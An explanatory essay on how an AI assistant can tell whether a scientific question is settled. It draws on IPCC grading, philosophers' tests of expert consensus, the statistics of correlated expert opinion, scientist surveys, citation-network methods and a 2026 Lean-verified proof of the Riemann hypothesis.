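# How AI assistants should track whether a scientific question is settled

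## What does it mean for a scientific question to be settled?

A scientific question is settled when evidence or proof has led the relevant experts to stop treating its answer as in doubt, as with whether the Earth goes round the Sun. It is open while the evidence does not yet favour one answer strongly enough to end their dispute, as with what dark matter consists of. Questions mostly move from open to settled, and sometimes back, so anyone who answers questions for other people has to keep up with the changes. This includes teachers, doctors, editors of reference books and now AI assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer questions in ordinary language. An assistant learns from text written at many different times, most of it before the user asks the question, so it can give an answer that was right when it was written but is wrong now.

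### Four things that the word runs together

People who call a question settled may mean that the evidence strongly favours one answer, that experts agree on it, that official bodies have adopted it, or that nobody in politics disputes it. These usually go together, which is why people use one word for all four, but any one can change without the others.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published major reports in 2013 and 2021. Between the two, better methods and new datasets added about 0.1°C to the estimate of how much the planet had warmed since the late nineteenth century, according to the *Summary for Policymakers* of the 2021 report, by Allan, Arias and colleagues. The revision gave no one a reason to change their mind about whether the planet had warmed.

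Expert agreement can move while the evidence sits still. In 2002 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman began to post a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about three-dimensional shapes. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which had offered $1 million for a solution, awarded the prize only in 2010. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains the delay by the prize rules, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance among mathematicians. Perelman's argument did not become more valid in the meantime. More people had worked through it. (One could reply that their checking was itself new evidence, and for everyone who relied on it, it was.)

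An agency can change its official position without citing new evidence, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did in 2025. On 19 January, its web page *Causes of Climate Change* put the probability that human activity was the dominant cause of warming since the 1950s above 95%. By 3 December, the agency had cut the half of the page about people and kept the half about natural causes, such as the Earth's orbit, the Sun and volcanoes. All ten references on the new page were already on the old one, and the agency even kept the sentence that natural causes alone cannot explain recent climate change. Expert opinion had not changed either. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said that the academies' reports still confirm the human cause, as Borenstein (2025) reported in *‘We look ridiculous’*. At about the same time, another page on the EPA's site still attributed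 most warming since the 1950s to people, according to E&E News' *EPA erases references to human-caused climate change from websites*, so the agency held two positions at once. It took down its climate research homepage in September 2026, as EDGI's *EPA’s Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark* (2026) records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention likewise rewrote its page on vaccines and autism in 2025.

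Political disputes about a scientific question can start or end without any new scientific evidence. In 1925 Tennessee made it a crime to teach human evolution in state schools and put a teacher, John Scopes, on trial. No new discovery in biology prompted the law or its repeal in 1967.

Whether a scientific question is settled depends on the evidence and on how experts judge it. Their agreement counts for more when they reached it by examining the evidence independently. An official statement or a political dispute may indicate what experts think, but neither can reopen a question by itself.

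### A status belongs to one claim, at one date

Climate science is too broad to be settled or open as a whole, because some of its claims are much better established than others. Allan and colleagues call the human influence on warming "unequivocal", stating it as fact with no probability attached. They are less certain about equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed doubled. Their best estimate is 3°C, with a "likely" range (a probability of at least about two in three) of 2.5°C to 4°C and a "very likely" range (at least nine in ten) of 2°C to 5°C. They have high confidence in the lower end of the "very likely" range but only medium confidence in the upper end.

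So "climate sensitivity is 3°C" states the middle of the assessment's range as a fact. The claim "climate sensitivity is above 2°C" is much closer to settled, though it concerns the same quantity and rests on the same evidence. How settled other claims about human influence are also depends on their scope, as a few grades from the 2021 summary show.

| Claim | Grade given by Allan and colleagues, 2021 |
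|---|---|
| Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Unequivocal |
| Human influence is the main driver of the worldwide retreat of glaciers since the 1990s | Very likely |
| Climate sensitivity lies between 2.5°C and 4°C | Likely |
| Human influence has contributed to the loss of ice from the Antarctic Ice Sheet | Limited evidence, medium agreement |

The IPCC rates evidence and agreement separately in its grade for Antarctica. These are two of the things people combine when they call a question "settled."

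Dates matter as much as scope. In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and no best estimate at all. A writer who credited it with a best estimate of 3°C in 2014 would have been wrong, and a writer who did so in 2022 would have been right. The wording on human influence hardened over the same years from "extremely likely", meaning a probability of at least 95%, to "unequivocal". Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a comparison of the two reports, sets the sentences side by side, and they turn out not to make quite the same claim. The 2013 sentence said that human influence had been the *dominant* cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century; the 2021 sentence says that human influence has warmed the planet, which is a weaker claim held with more certainty. Part of the apparent gain in confidence therefore comes from a change of claim. (The 2021 summary deals with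 the size of the human share elsewhere: it puts human-caused warming at about 1.07°C by the 2010s and the effect of natural drivers within 0.1°C either way.)

Carbon Brief also quotes the IPCC author Ed Hawkins, who pointed out that every government had agreed to the word "unequivocal". The summary is therefore both a report of expert judgement and an official position. If a future edition is worded differently, readers will have to look beyond the summary to find out which of the two has changed.

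### The cleanest case: a proof

Mathematics offers the clearest example of a change in status. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the important zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if this is true, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Computers had confirmed the pattern for trillions of zeros, which in most sciences would have settled the question long ago. But mathematicians require a proof, and for 167 years they had none, so the question stayed open.

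On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published it without a conventional paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

A successful check in Lean shows that the code proves the statement written in it, but somebody still has to make sure that this is the statement people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If someone writes it in Lean with the standard type for natural numbers, it becomes false, because that type includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The problem also occurred in practice when OpenAI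 released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026. Some 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Because they did this before any proof existed, nobody could narrow the question to fit a proof.

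The rest took a day. On 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
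- Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the argument.

The independent checkers guard against errors in Lean itself, which had a bug earlier in the year that bore on whether it could accept a false proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which another independent program went through nearly 1.5 million declarations and found no error. A much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines, passed the same kind of test on 26 November.

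The Riemann hypothesis is therefore settled as true. Number theorists have published many theorems that begin "assume the Riemann hypothesis", and those results now hold without that assumption, although nobody has revised the papers.

Official recognition has been slower. On 4 December, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for this problem too, called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but it has not awarded the prize. Under its principles, a proof must be correct and also have the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, which is still developing. Rubinstein has drafted a guide to the proof in classical language, but the 265-page version of 22 November still does not prove thirteen of its statements outright. Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is different from being able to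 explain why, so an assistant would be wrong to call the hypothesis open because the prize is unpaid, or to imply that mathematicians already fully understand the proof.

### Why observation seldom supplies a date

Nobody can name the day on which human-caused warming became settled, because a claim about the physical world rests on measurements. Each measurement has its own errors, and later ones may count against the claim. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is finite, so anyone with a large enough computer can check whether it is correct, and later observations cannot overturn it.

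The lines of evidence may also disagree, and then somebody has to weigh them, as happened with climate sensitivity. The climate models available for the 2021 report gave a higher sensitivity on average than the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. Allan and colleagues trace the models' higher values to clouds, whose amplifying effect was about 20% larger than in the previous generation of models. The IPCC reached its estimate by weighing the models alongside other evidence, a judgement that no program could certify overnight.

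Physicists can sometimes come close to dating when a question was settled, because they fix the test in advance. On 4 July 2012, two teams at CERN announced a new particle after their signals had reached the field's threshold for a discovery. They still waited until the following March, when they had more data, to call it a Higgs boson. Most empirical questions have no such threshold. Experts stop arguing one by one, and it becomes clear that the question is settled only later, when a review notes that the dispute has ended.

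### How a language model comes by its answers

An AI assistant is built around a language model. Its developers collect enormous amounts of text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well how each passage continues. Predicting well requires facts, so a model that can complete "the capital of France is" has in some sense learned the answer. But the model learns a blend of what many people wrote at many times, in which often-repeated statements tend to weigh more, rather than a list of dated facts. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2026 learned from generations of text that treats the Riemann hypothesis as open and from no text that reports the proof, so it will call the hypothesis open unless it is given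 newer information. Moving the cutoff to December 2026 would help less than one might expect, because it would add only a few weeks of new text to all the old text.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and gives the model the documents it finds along with the user's question. The model can then use text from after its cutoff. Retrieval doesn't change the model itself, so the same model may give the stale answer again without the search. The result also depends on which documents the search finds. The Naru News explainer, checked on 21 November 2026, lists the Riemann hypothesis as still under examination, but the Lean community published its certificate the same day. A search for the causes of climate change can return either version of the EPA's page, both at government addresses. The version that names the main cause has a banner marking it as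 historical material.

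## When is agreement among experts good evidence that a claim is true?

When a search returns two versions of a government page on climate change, the reader has to decide which to believe. Few readers can check the physics, so most have to judge the people making the claims. Plato raised this problem in a dialogue where Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor can tell a doctor from someone pretending to be one. In recent answers, how experts came to agree matters more than how many of them agree.

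### Judging experts from outside

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject that he trusts. He may still have five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the two experts give, including how each answers the other
- the views of other experts on the same question
- what third parties think of the two experts' competence, as shown by their degrees and posts, for example
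- any interest or bias that might sway either of them
- how often each has been right before.

When two experts disagree, their arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't check the premises. The novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman counts this as a sign of expertise, though a shaky one, since a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Ordinary people in 2001 could not say whether the Sun would be eclipsed over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking at the sky. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't, so it is reasonable to trust them and, to some extent, the students they train.

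Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers tests that a citizen with a high-school education and a web connection could apply. She ranks speakers on an eight-step scale from laypeople to the leaders of a field, and the weight they deserve rises most steeply once they are publishing research in it. She also looks for signs of dishonesty, such as money from an interested party or quotations out of context, and asks whether speakers answer their critics. In her example, a man denies evolution because, he says, there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale. When the man just repeats his claim, even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

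Anderson then asks whether the trustworthy experts agree, which a citizen can learn from surveys of the literature, surveys of experts and reports by leading scientific bodies. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until these experts agree, and then to accept the consensus even if a handful of scientists dissent. She tried this on human-caused warming, starting from the first result of a Google search, and found all three kinds of evidence within a few links.

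Most of these tests assess individual experts. But a field of competent, honest people can still be wrong if they have all made the same mistake, and counting how many of them agree won't reveal it.

### Why a hundred experts may count for five

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a listener knows the guru's opinion, the agreement of a thousand followers is no further evidence that the opinion is true.

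He proves this with probabilities, and some invented numbers make the proof easier to follow. Suppose that an expert, X, would accept a certain claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. X's acceptance is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it should move an undecided listener from 50% to 80%. Now a second expert, Y, accepts the claim too. The strength of the two opinions together is

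[P(X accepts, if true) / P(X accepts, if false)] × [P(Y accepts, given that X does, if true) / P(Y accepts, given that X does, if false)]

The first factor is 4. If Y is as good as X and reached the conclusion separately, the second factor is also 4. The product is 16, which means odds of 16 to 1, so the listener should be about 94% confident. If Y copies X, Y agrees whether the claim is true or false, so the second factor is 1 and the listener should stay at 80%. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y copies only occasionally but is equally likely to do so when X is right and when X is wrong. It adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right. Y can achieve this by running a separate experiment, or by listening to X's reasons and looking hard for flaws in them.

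Real experts mostly fall somewhere between copying and full independence. A standard result in statistics shows how much their agreement loses. Suppose that n experts each estimate a quantity, such as climate sensitivity, and someone takes the average. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, the average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

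To derive the formula, let σ² be the variance of each expert's error, meaning the average squared error. The average of all n estimates then has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent estimates has error variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the result.

If the errors of 100 experts have an average pairwise correlation of r = 0.2, the group is equivalent to 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 4.8, independent experts. Adding 900 more experts of the same kind raises this effective number only to 4.98, and it can never exceed 1/r = 5, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from expert to expert and doesn't reduce the ones they share.

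| Correlation between errors (r) | 10 experts count for | 100 experts count for | 1,000 experts count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

One equally accurate outsider, whose errors are independent of the hundred experts' errors, would add more evidence than the extra 900 experts. With suitable weighting, adding that outsider's opinion raises the evidence from the equivalent of 4.8 independent opinions to 5.8.

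The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated and that each estimate gets the same weight. It also assumes that the errors aren't biased in one direction. If everyone uses thermometers that read half a degree high, the average will be half a degree high however large n is, and nobody could detect the error by comparing the experts' estimates. The formula applies only to numerical estimates, so yes-or-no verdicts require something like Goldman's ratios. The 0.2 used here is only an illustration. In practice, r is hard to measure because doing so requires many past questions whose answers later became known.

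The formula also leaves out how accurate each opinion is, which matters for an objection by Boaz Miller. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), he points out that experts who argue with one another and divide up the work often do better than people working alone, although their opinions become less independent. Suppose that discussion raises r among the hundred experts from 0.2 to 0.4 but cuts each one's error variance to a third. Their effective number drops from 4.8 to 2.5, yet the error variance of their average still falls by about a third. A large enough gain in individual accuracy can therefore outweigh some loss of independence.

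David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that non-independent opinions are always worthless. One possible exception is the opinion of a guru's followers. If people are good at choosing gurus, a large following is some evidence that the guru is reliable. But the followers' support then counts as a judgment of the guru's competence, the third item on Goldman's list, and not as independent evidence for what the guru says.

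### What else could explain the agreement

Miller treats a consensus as a fact that needs explaining. The experts may agree because they know the answer, because they were lucky, because something misled them all, or because they had reasons unconnected with the truth to agree in public. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists drafted a report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. They hid their major disagreements about how much radiation was safe, because they worried that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists looked divided and thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

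Miller argues that knowledge is likely to be the best explanation of a consensus to the extent that the consensus meets three conditions. The experts must share standards of evidence and basic terms, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Varied lines of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. The experts must also be socially diverse.

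Varied evidence isn't enough, because experts may agree for reasons other than knowledge. Miller imagines that population studies and chemical analyses all find passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies funded every one of them. The evidence is varied, but the funding explains the agreement better than knowledge does. A consensus among scientists with different funders and employers, including both smokers and non-smokers, would be harder to attribute to anything but knowledge. Such diversity also guards against influences that nobody has thought of, much as randomisation does in a clinical trial.

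In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an extract from her 2019 book *Why Trust Science?*, the historian Naomi Oreskes compares trusting scientists to trusting plumbers. Plumbers train to fix pipes and generally do it well, and scientists train to study the world and have a long record of success. But individual scientists can be foolish or corrupt, so she bases much of that trust on vetting by other scientists, through peer review, arguments at conferences and attempts to build on published work. In an interview, Radsken's *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, she names five elements of trustworthy science: consensus, diversity, method, evidence and values. She thinks scientists always have values and should discuss them openly.

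The philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) argues in *What is future-proof science?* that an outsider shouldn't try to analyse the scientific evidence at all. His rule is that a claim will last as long as science does if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says no claim that met these criteria has ever been overturned.

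### "Scientists have been wrong before"

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed successful theories that scientists later abandoned, including phlogiston, caloric (a fluid that was supposed to be heat) and the ether that was supposed to carry light. Laudan's readers have asked why today's successful theories should be any different if so many earlier ones turned out to be false.

One answer is that if the argument worked against every claim, people would not know that the Sun is a star or that smoking causes cancer, as Vickers observes in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*. So the argument must go wrong somewhere, but this answer doesn't show where.

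Phlogiston, caloric and the ether were all hidden things that scientists inferred from their effects. In *The Historical Challenge to Future-Proof Science*, a chapter of his book, Vickers says that most of the claims he considers safe concern things people can observe, in a broad sense. Scientists also did not all believe in these hidden things. Miller notes that some eighteenth-century researchers who used caloric in their reasoning thought it was real, while others treated it as a convenient device. A community split like that would fail the 95% test.

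Many claims of an overturned theory also still hold. Engineers still use Newton's equations for bridges and satellites because Einstein's theory gives nearly the same results at low speeds. Someone who had claimed only that Newton's equations work for bridges would not have to retract anything. But it is hard to know in advance which parts of a theory will survive. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* argues that we can tell only in hindsight that a part was not essential to the theory's success. This uncertainty is a good reason to grade narrow claims separately, as the IPCC does.

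The best evidence for Vickers's view comes from cases where scientists reached a solid consensus about something before they could observe it directly. Geologists agreed that continents drift, and instruments later tracked the movement. Chemists agreed that the benzene molecule is a ring, and microscopes later showed it. In every such case, he says, the consensus was right. Groupthink can't explain this agreement between consensus and observation, because the observations didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

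His claim of a perfect record calls for more caution. Nobody polled physicists in 1890, so a historian has to guess whether 95% of them would have called something a fact. Knowing which claims later failed can tempt the historian to find hesitation in the communities that were wrong. Large, international and diverse communities are also fairly new, so many of their claims have had only a few decades in which to fail. Even a record of 100 independent cases with no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The history supports saying that a reversal is very unlikely, but not that a claim will stand for ever.

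Oreskes is more cautious about permanence. Vickers quotes her view that scientific truths are "perishable", though he accepts that she wants people to trust science now. Her book's second chapter covers five cases in which science went wrong, including eugenics and the rejection of continental drift, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Why Trust Science*. She argues that people could have seen warning signs at the time in each case, according to a review by Technology and Society. If so, outsiders could use such signs to judge a consensus. But she chose the cases knowing how they had turned out, and a fairer test would be to look for the same signs in a present-day consensus and wait to see whether it holds up.

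### Is dissent the normal state of science?

The philosopher Miriam Solomon thinks consensus gets too much respect. In her book *Social Empiricism* (2001), as Miller explains it, she argues that scientists should divide themselves among rival theories in proportion to each theory's successes, such as correct predictions and working technologies. In her view, a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the successes, which is rare, so dissent should usually continue. She also argues that many past consensuses formed because unrelated pressures happened to push people the same way.

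Miller supports her with the history of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them. An influential 1954 paper by a prominent scientist had seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies also made much more money from antacids, which patients had to keep taking, than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize.

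Another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, thought such different pressures were very unlikely to line up by chance in a large and varied group. Miller replies that this is true only of complete agreement. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them do is about 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. The calculation shows that unanimity is the wrong thing to look for, but not that biases often line up, because the 95% figure already has everyone leaning heavily towards the claim.

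Solomon's argument is mainly about what scientists should work on. A field needs some people to pursue ideas that most of their colleagues doubt, as Marshall did, but a patient choosing a treatment today needs to know how likely each option is to work. Anderson cites Solomon on the value of diverse research and still advises laypeople to accept a consensus once diverse researchers have converged on it. Solomon's own condition also leaves room for settled questions, since some claims, such as the claim that continents move, have no rival with any success of its own.

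Stories about vindicated outsiders make dissenters seem more likely to be right than they are. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) examined the first ten names on a popular list of ridiculed mavericks who were later proved right, and concluded that the list was not very impressive. Radsken quotes Oreskes as saying that some renegades are right, "but most of the time they are just renegades". Neither source estimates how often renegades are right, which would require counting the forgotten ones who were wrong.

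### Careers and money

Scientists may agree because disagreeing could lose them grants, jobs or the approval of their reviewers. In an extreme case, Soviet biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation risked being sent to the Gulag, so agreement among Soviet biologists was no evidence that the theory was true.

Funding can also affect research in milder ways. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis by Friedberg and colleagues of published studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove that the money changed the results, because companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising. But readers should still want to know who paid for a study. Oreskes recommends extra scrutiny for industry-funded research, such as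 another round of review, but doesn't suggest discarding it.

Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field. If everyone in a discipline overstates its findings to win funding, a novice who asks for a second opinion gets the same overstatement. In the formula, r is then high, but nobody outside the field can tell.

Defenders of science can reply that scientists also have a reason to challenge a consensus, since the surest route to fame is to show that everyone else was mistaken. Marshall and Warren were rewarded for doing this, but only after the mistaken consensus had lasted for three decades. Agreement among people with different incentives is more convincing. If researchers in rival disciplines and countries, with different employers and funders, all accept a claim, conformity can explain their agreement only if they all face pressure to accept the same claim. Sometimes they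 do, as with ulcers. But anyone who suspects conformity in a particular field can look for a common pressure, and should become less suspicious if there isn't one.

### What an AI assistant can check from text

An AI assistant isn't quite the novice that Goldman had in mind. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to handle a dispute between experts: assess the issue oneself, or assess the people. Philosophers chose the second because novices lack the experts' training. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof that the Lean community certified in November 2026. A model that can do this can sometimes assess the issue itself, especially in mathematics, where the whole argument is written out. In most other sciences, much of what matters is never published, including failed experiments and doubts that colleagues share only in conversation.

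For those questions an assistant has to fall back on the philosophers' criteria, and it can apply some of them much better than others.

| Criterion | What text can show | What takes knowledge of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise (Goldman, Anderson) | Degrees, posts, publications, prizes | Which journals and prizes specialists respect |
| Answering critics (Anderson) | Whether a reply addresses the objection | Whether silence means defeat or boredom with an old argument |
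| Interests (Goldman, Anderson, Oreskes) | Declared funding | Undeclared funding and pressures that everyone shares |
| Varied evidence (Miller) | The methods and datasets that papers name | Hidden overlaps, such as a common calibration |
| Diversity (Miller, Oreskes, Vickers) | Countries, institutions, disciplines | Whether people trained together and can safely disagree |
| At least 95% would call it a fact (Vickers) | Published surveys and assessments | What experts would say in private |

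Reading a report may not reveal whether experts agree. An assistant given only the 1956 radiation report would conclude that the geneticists agreed, because they had kept their disagreement out of it.

Text also makes the guru problem worse, because one press release can lead to hundreds of news articles that each look like separate support for the same finding. Often-repeated statements tend to weigh more in training, so a language model may in effect count repetitions as independent evidence. The assistant can make the same mistake during retrieval if it treats ten search results as ten independent sources.

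Unlike Anderson's citizen, an assistant has time to trace each article to the study behind it, count the studies, and check whether they share authors, data or funders. If nine reviews depend on the same two trials, the assistant should tell the user that the evidence comes from two trials. These checks find only documented overlaps. To find others, the assistant would need to ask a specialist how the field works or find an account by someone who has studied it closely.

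## How is scientific agreement measured, and how often do accepted answers change?

An assistant rarely has to work out from individual papers whether experts agree, because others have tried to measure it. They have polled scientists, counted the positions that papers take, mapped who cites whom and convened panels to grade the evidence. Each method measures something slightly different, so two methods can give different results for the same claim.

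### Polling scientists

Vickers's rule for lasting claims requires that at least 95% of a large and diverse community would call the claim a fact, and checking this takes a survey. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, describe one they ran in June 2023. They collected the public email addresses of 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. At nearly every institution, a colleague sent each scientist a short invitation with a personal link that allowed one vote. The link let the scientist choose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to the statement that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19.

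About 34% of those surveyed responded, a good rate for this kind of survey (the leading survey on climate change got 25%). Of those who responded, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed. Taken literally, the 95% rule would therefore not count the viral cause of COVID-19 as a safe scientific fact.

Lack of expertise doesn't explain the shortfall, since 93.5% of the physicists agreed. Some scientists may hold that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, or may choose "neutral" to avoid answering. The wording of the statement also matters. At CONICET, Argentina's leading public research institution, only 78% agreed. When the team asked its scientists again six months later, this time in Spanish and with "scientific evidence shows us" in place of "beyond reasonable doubt", 142 of 143 respondents agreed.

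Vickers and colleagues propose 93% as a baseline, the score that a solid consensus gets with this method. Researchers who use the same wording in a later survey should then look for about 93%, not 100%. That is sensible, but one statement is weak evidence for a baseline when a change in wording can move an institution's score by twenty points.

The published margin of error, 0.6 points either way, covers only random sampling error. Two-thirds of the scientists never answered, and agreement could have been anywhere from 32% to 98% depending on their views. Neither extreme is likely, but agreement was 95.2% after the first 4,505 votes, which implies only about 89% among the 2,302 people who voted later. Those who never voted may be more like the late voters.

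The survey team now runs a permanent network, C-SCOPE, which more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to join. In *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues used the method after two announcements in 2025. After the first, about possible traces of biological activity on the distant planet K2-18b, 6.6% of the astrobiologists who replied agreed that scientists had probably found life there. After the second, about a rock on Mars, 15.1% agreed. The team plans to repeat both surveys in 2028 to measure how opinion on the same statements changes over three years. Because the votes are anonymous, nobody will be able to tell which individuals changed their minds.

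An agreement percentage means little without the statement people voted on. In 2024, 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists agreed that life of some kind is likely to exist elsewhere in the universe, according to Durham University's *Do aliens exist?*. That is just seven points below the score for COVID-19, but the astrobiologists agreed only that such life is likely. Nobody has found any, so whether it exists is still an open question.

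Surveys also put petitions in proportion. The Discovery Institute, which opposes the theory of evolution, has gathered more than 1,000 signatures from scientists, including engineers and surgeons. On so broad a definition the world has at least 10 million scientists, so the list is compatible with 99.99% agreement. (It doesn't prove 99.99% agreement either, because nobody asked the rest.)

### Counting papers and citations

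Another method is to collect the papers on a topic, read each abstract, and record whether it endorses the claim, rejects it or takes no position. The best-known count, by John Cook and colleagues in 2013, covered 11,944 abstracts on climate change. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans are causing global warming. The headline figure of 97% is the share of the remaining abstracts that endorsed the claim.

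When a paper doesn't state a position on a claim, it is hard to tell what its authors think. The more settled a claim is, the fewer papers may state it, as astronomers no longer write that the Earth goes round the Sun. Authors may also leave a claim out because their paper is about something else. Vickers and colleagues add that the exact claim may not appear in the literature at all, and that papers from several years don't show what scientists think now. Counting papers also gives more weight to research groups that publish a lot.

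Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to avoid reading the papers. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), they treated the papers on a question as a network, with a link wherever one cites another. Software then divides the network into groups that cite one another more than chance would predict. The usual measure of how well the groups separate is modularity:

Q = sum over all groups of [share of links inside the group − (group's share of all link ends)²]

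If two equal camps have 100 links and 90 of them stay inside a camp, Q = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, because random linking would keep about 50 inside. If the camps later merge and only 55 links stay inside the old boundaries, Q for that division falls to 0.05. According to a grant summary on Grantome, Shwed and Bearman expected divisions to matter less as a consensus forms, and found this in six cases that now count as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't.

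Critics of Shwed and Bearman's use of citations to measure agreement objected that a paper may cite another to attack it. Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would require expert judgement, which their method was meant to avoid. They also described the paths research can take. Climate research moved in a spiral, with each answer quickly raising new questions, while smoking research in the 1950s kept returning to old ones. Research on autism and vaccines stayed flat because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

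The method can suggest that a dispute has ended, but someone still has to read the papers to learn which side won. Groups may also form around subjects rather than opinions. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals, found that modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008, which may only mean that researchers specialised. Modularity fell sharply when the journals began to print discipline-like labels on their articles, so it can't alone show what experts believe.

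### Grading the evidence

Formal assessments come closest to what people want to know, because specialists read the evidence and state how far it supports a claim. In medicine most of them use GRADE, a system that rates certainty separately for each outcome of a treatment:

- **High:** the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it could be substantially different.
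- **Low:** the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate.
- **Very low:** the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high, and evidence from observation usually starts with a rating of low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that unwelcome results went unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if, for instance, the effect is very large or grows with the dose. This matters for research on smoking, because a trial that made people smoke would be unethical.

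The IPCC uses two scales to describe how certain its findings are. The first expresses **confidence** as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and their confidence rises with both. Confidence is a judgement and has no percentage attached. The second scale expresses **likelihood**, for findings to which the authors can assign a probability.

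| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a "likely" finding may have a probability of 70% or 95%, and an assistant that converts "likely" to "66%" has made up a number.

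More detailed scales tend to fail in practice. A European project on environment and health began with nine criteria for the state of knowledge, each with five levels. *How can scientists bring research to use* reports that experts found the scheme hard to apply and its results nearly impossible to summarise, so the project switched to a single five-step confidence scale like the IPCC's.

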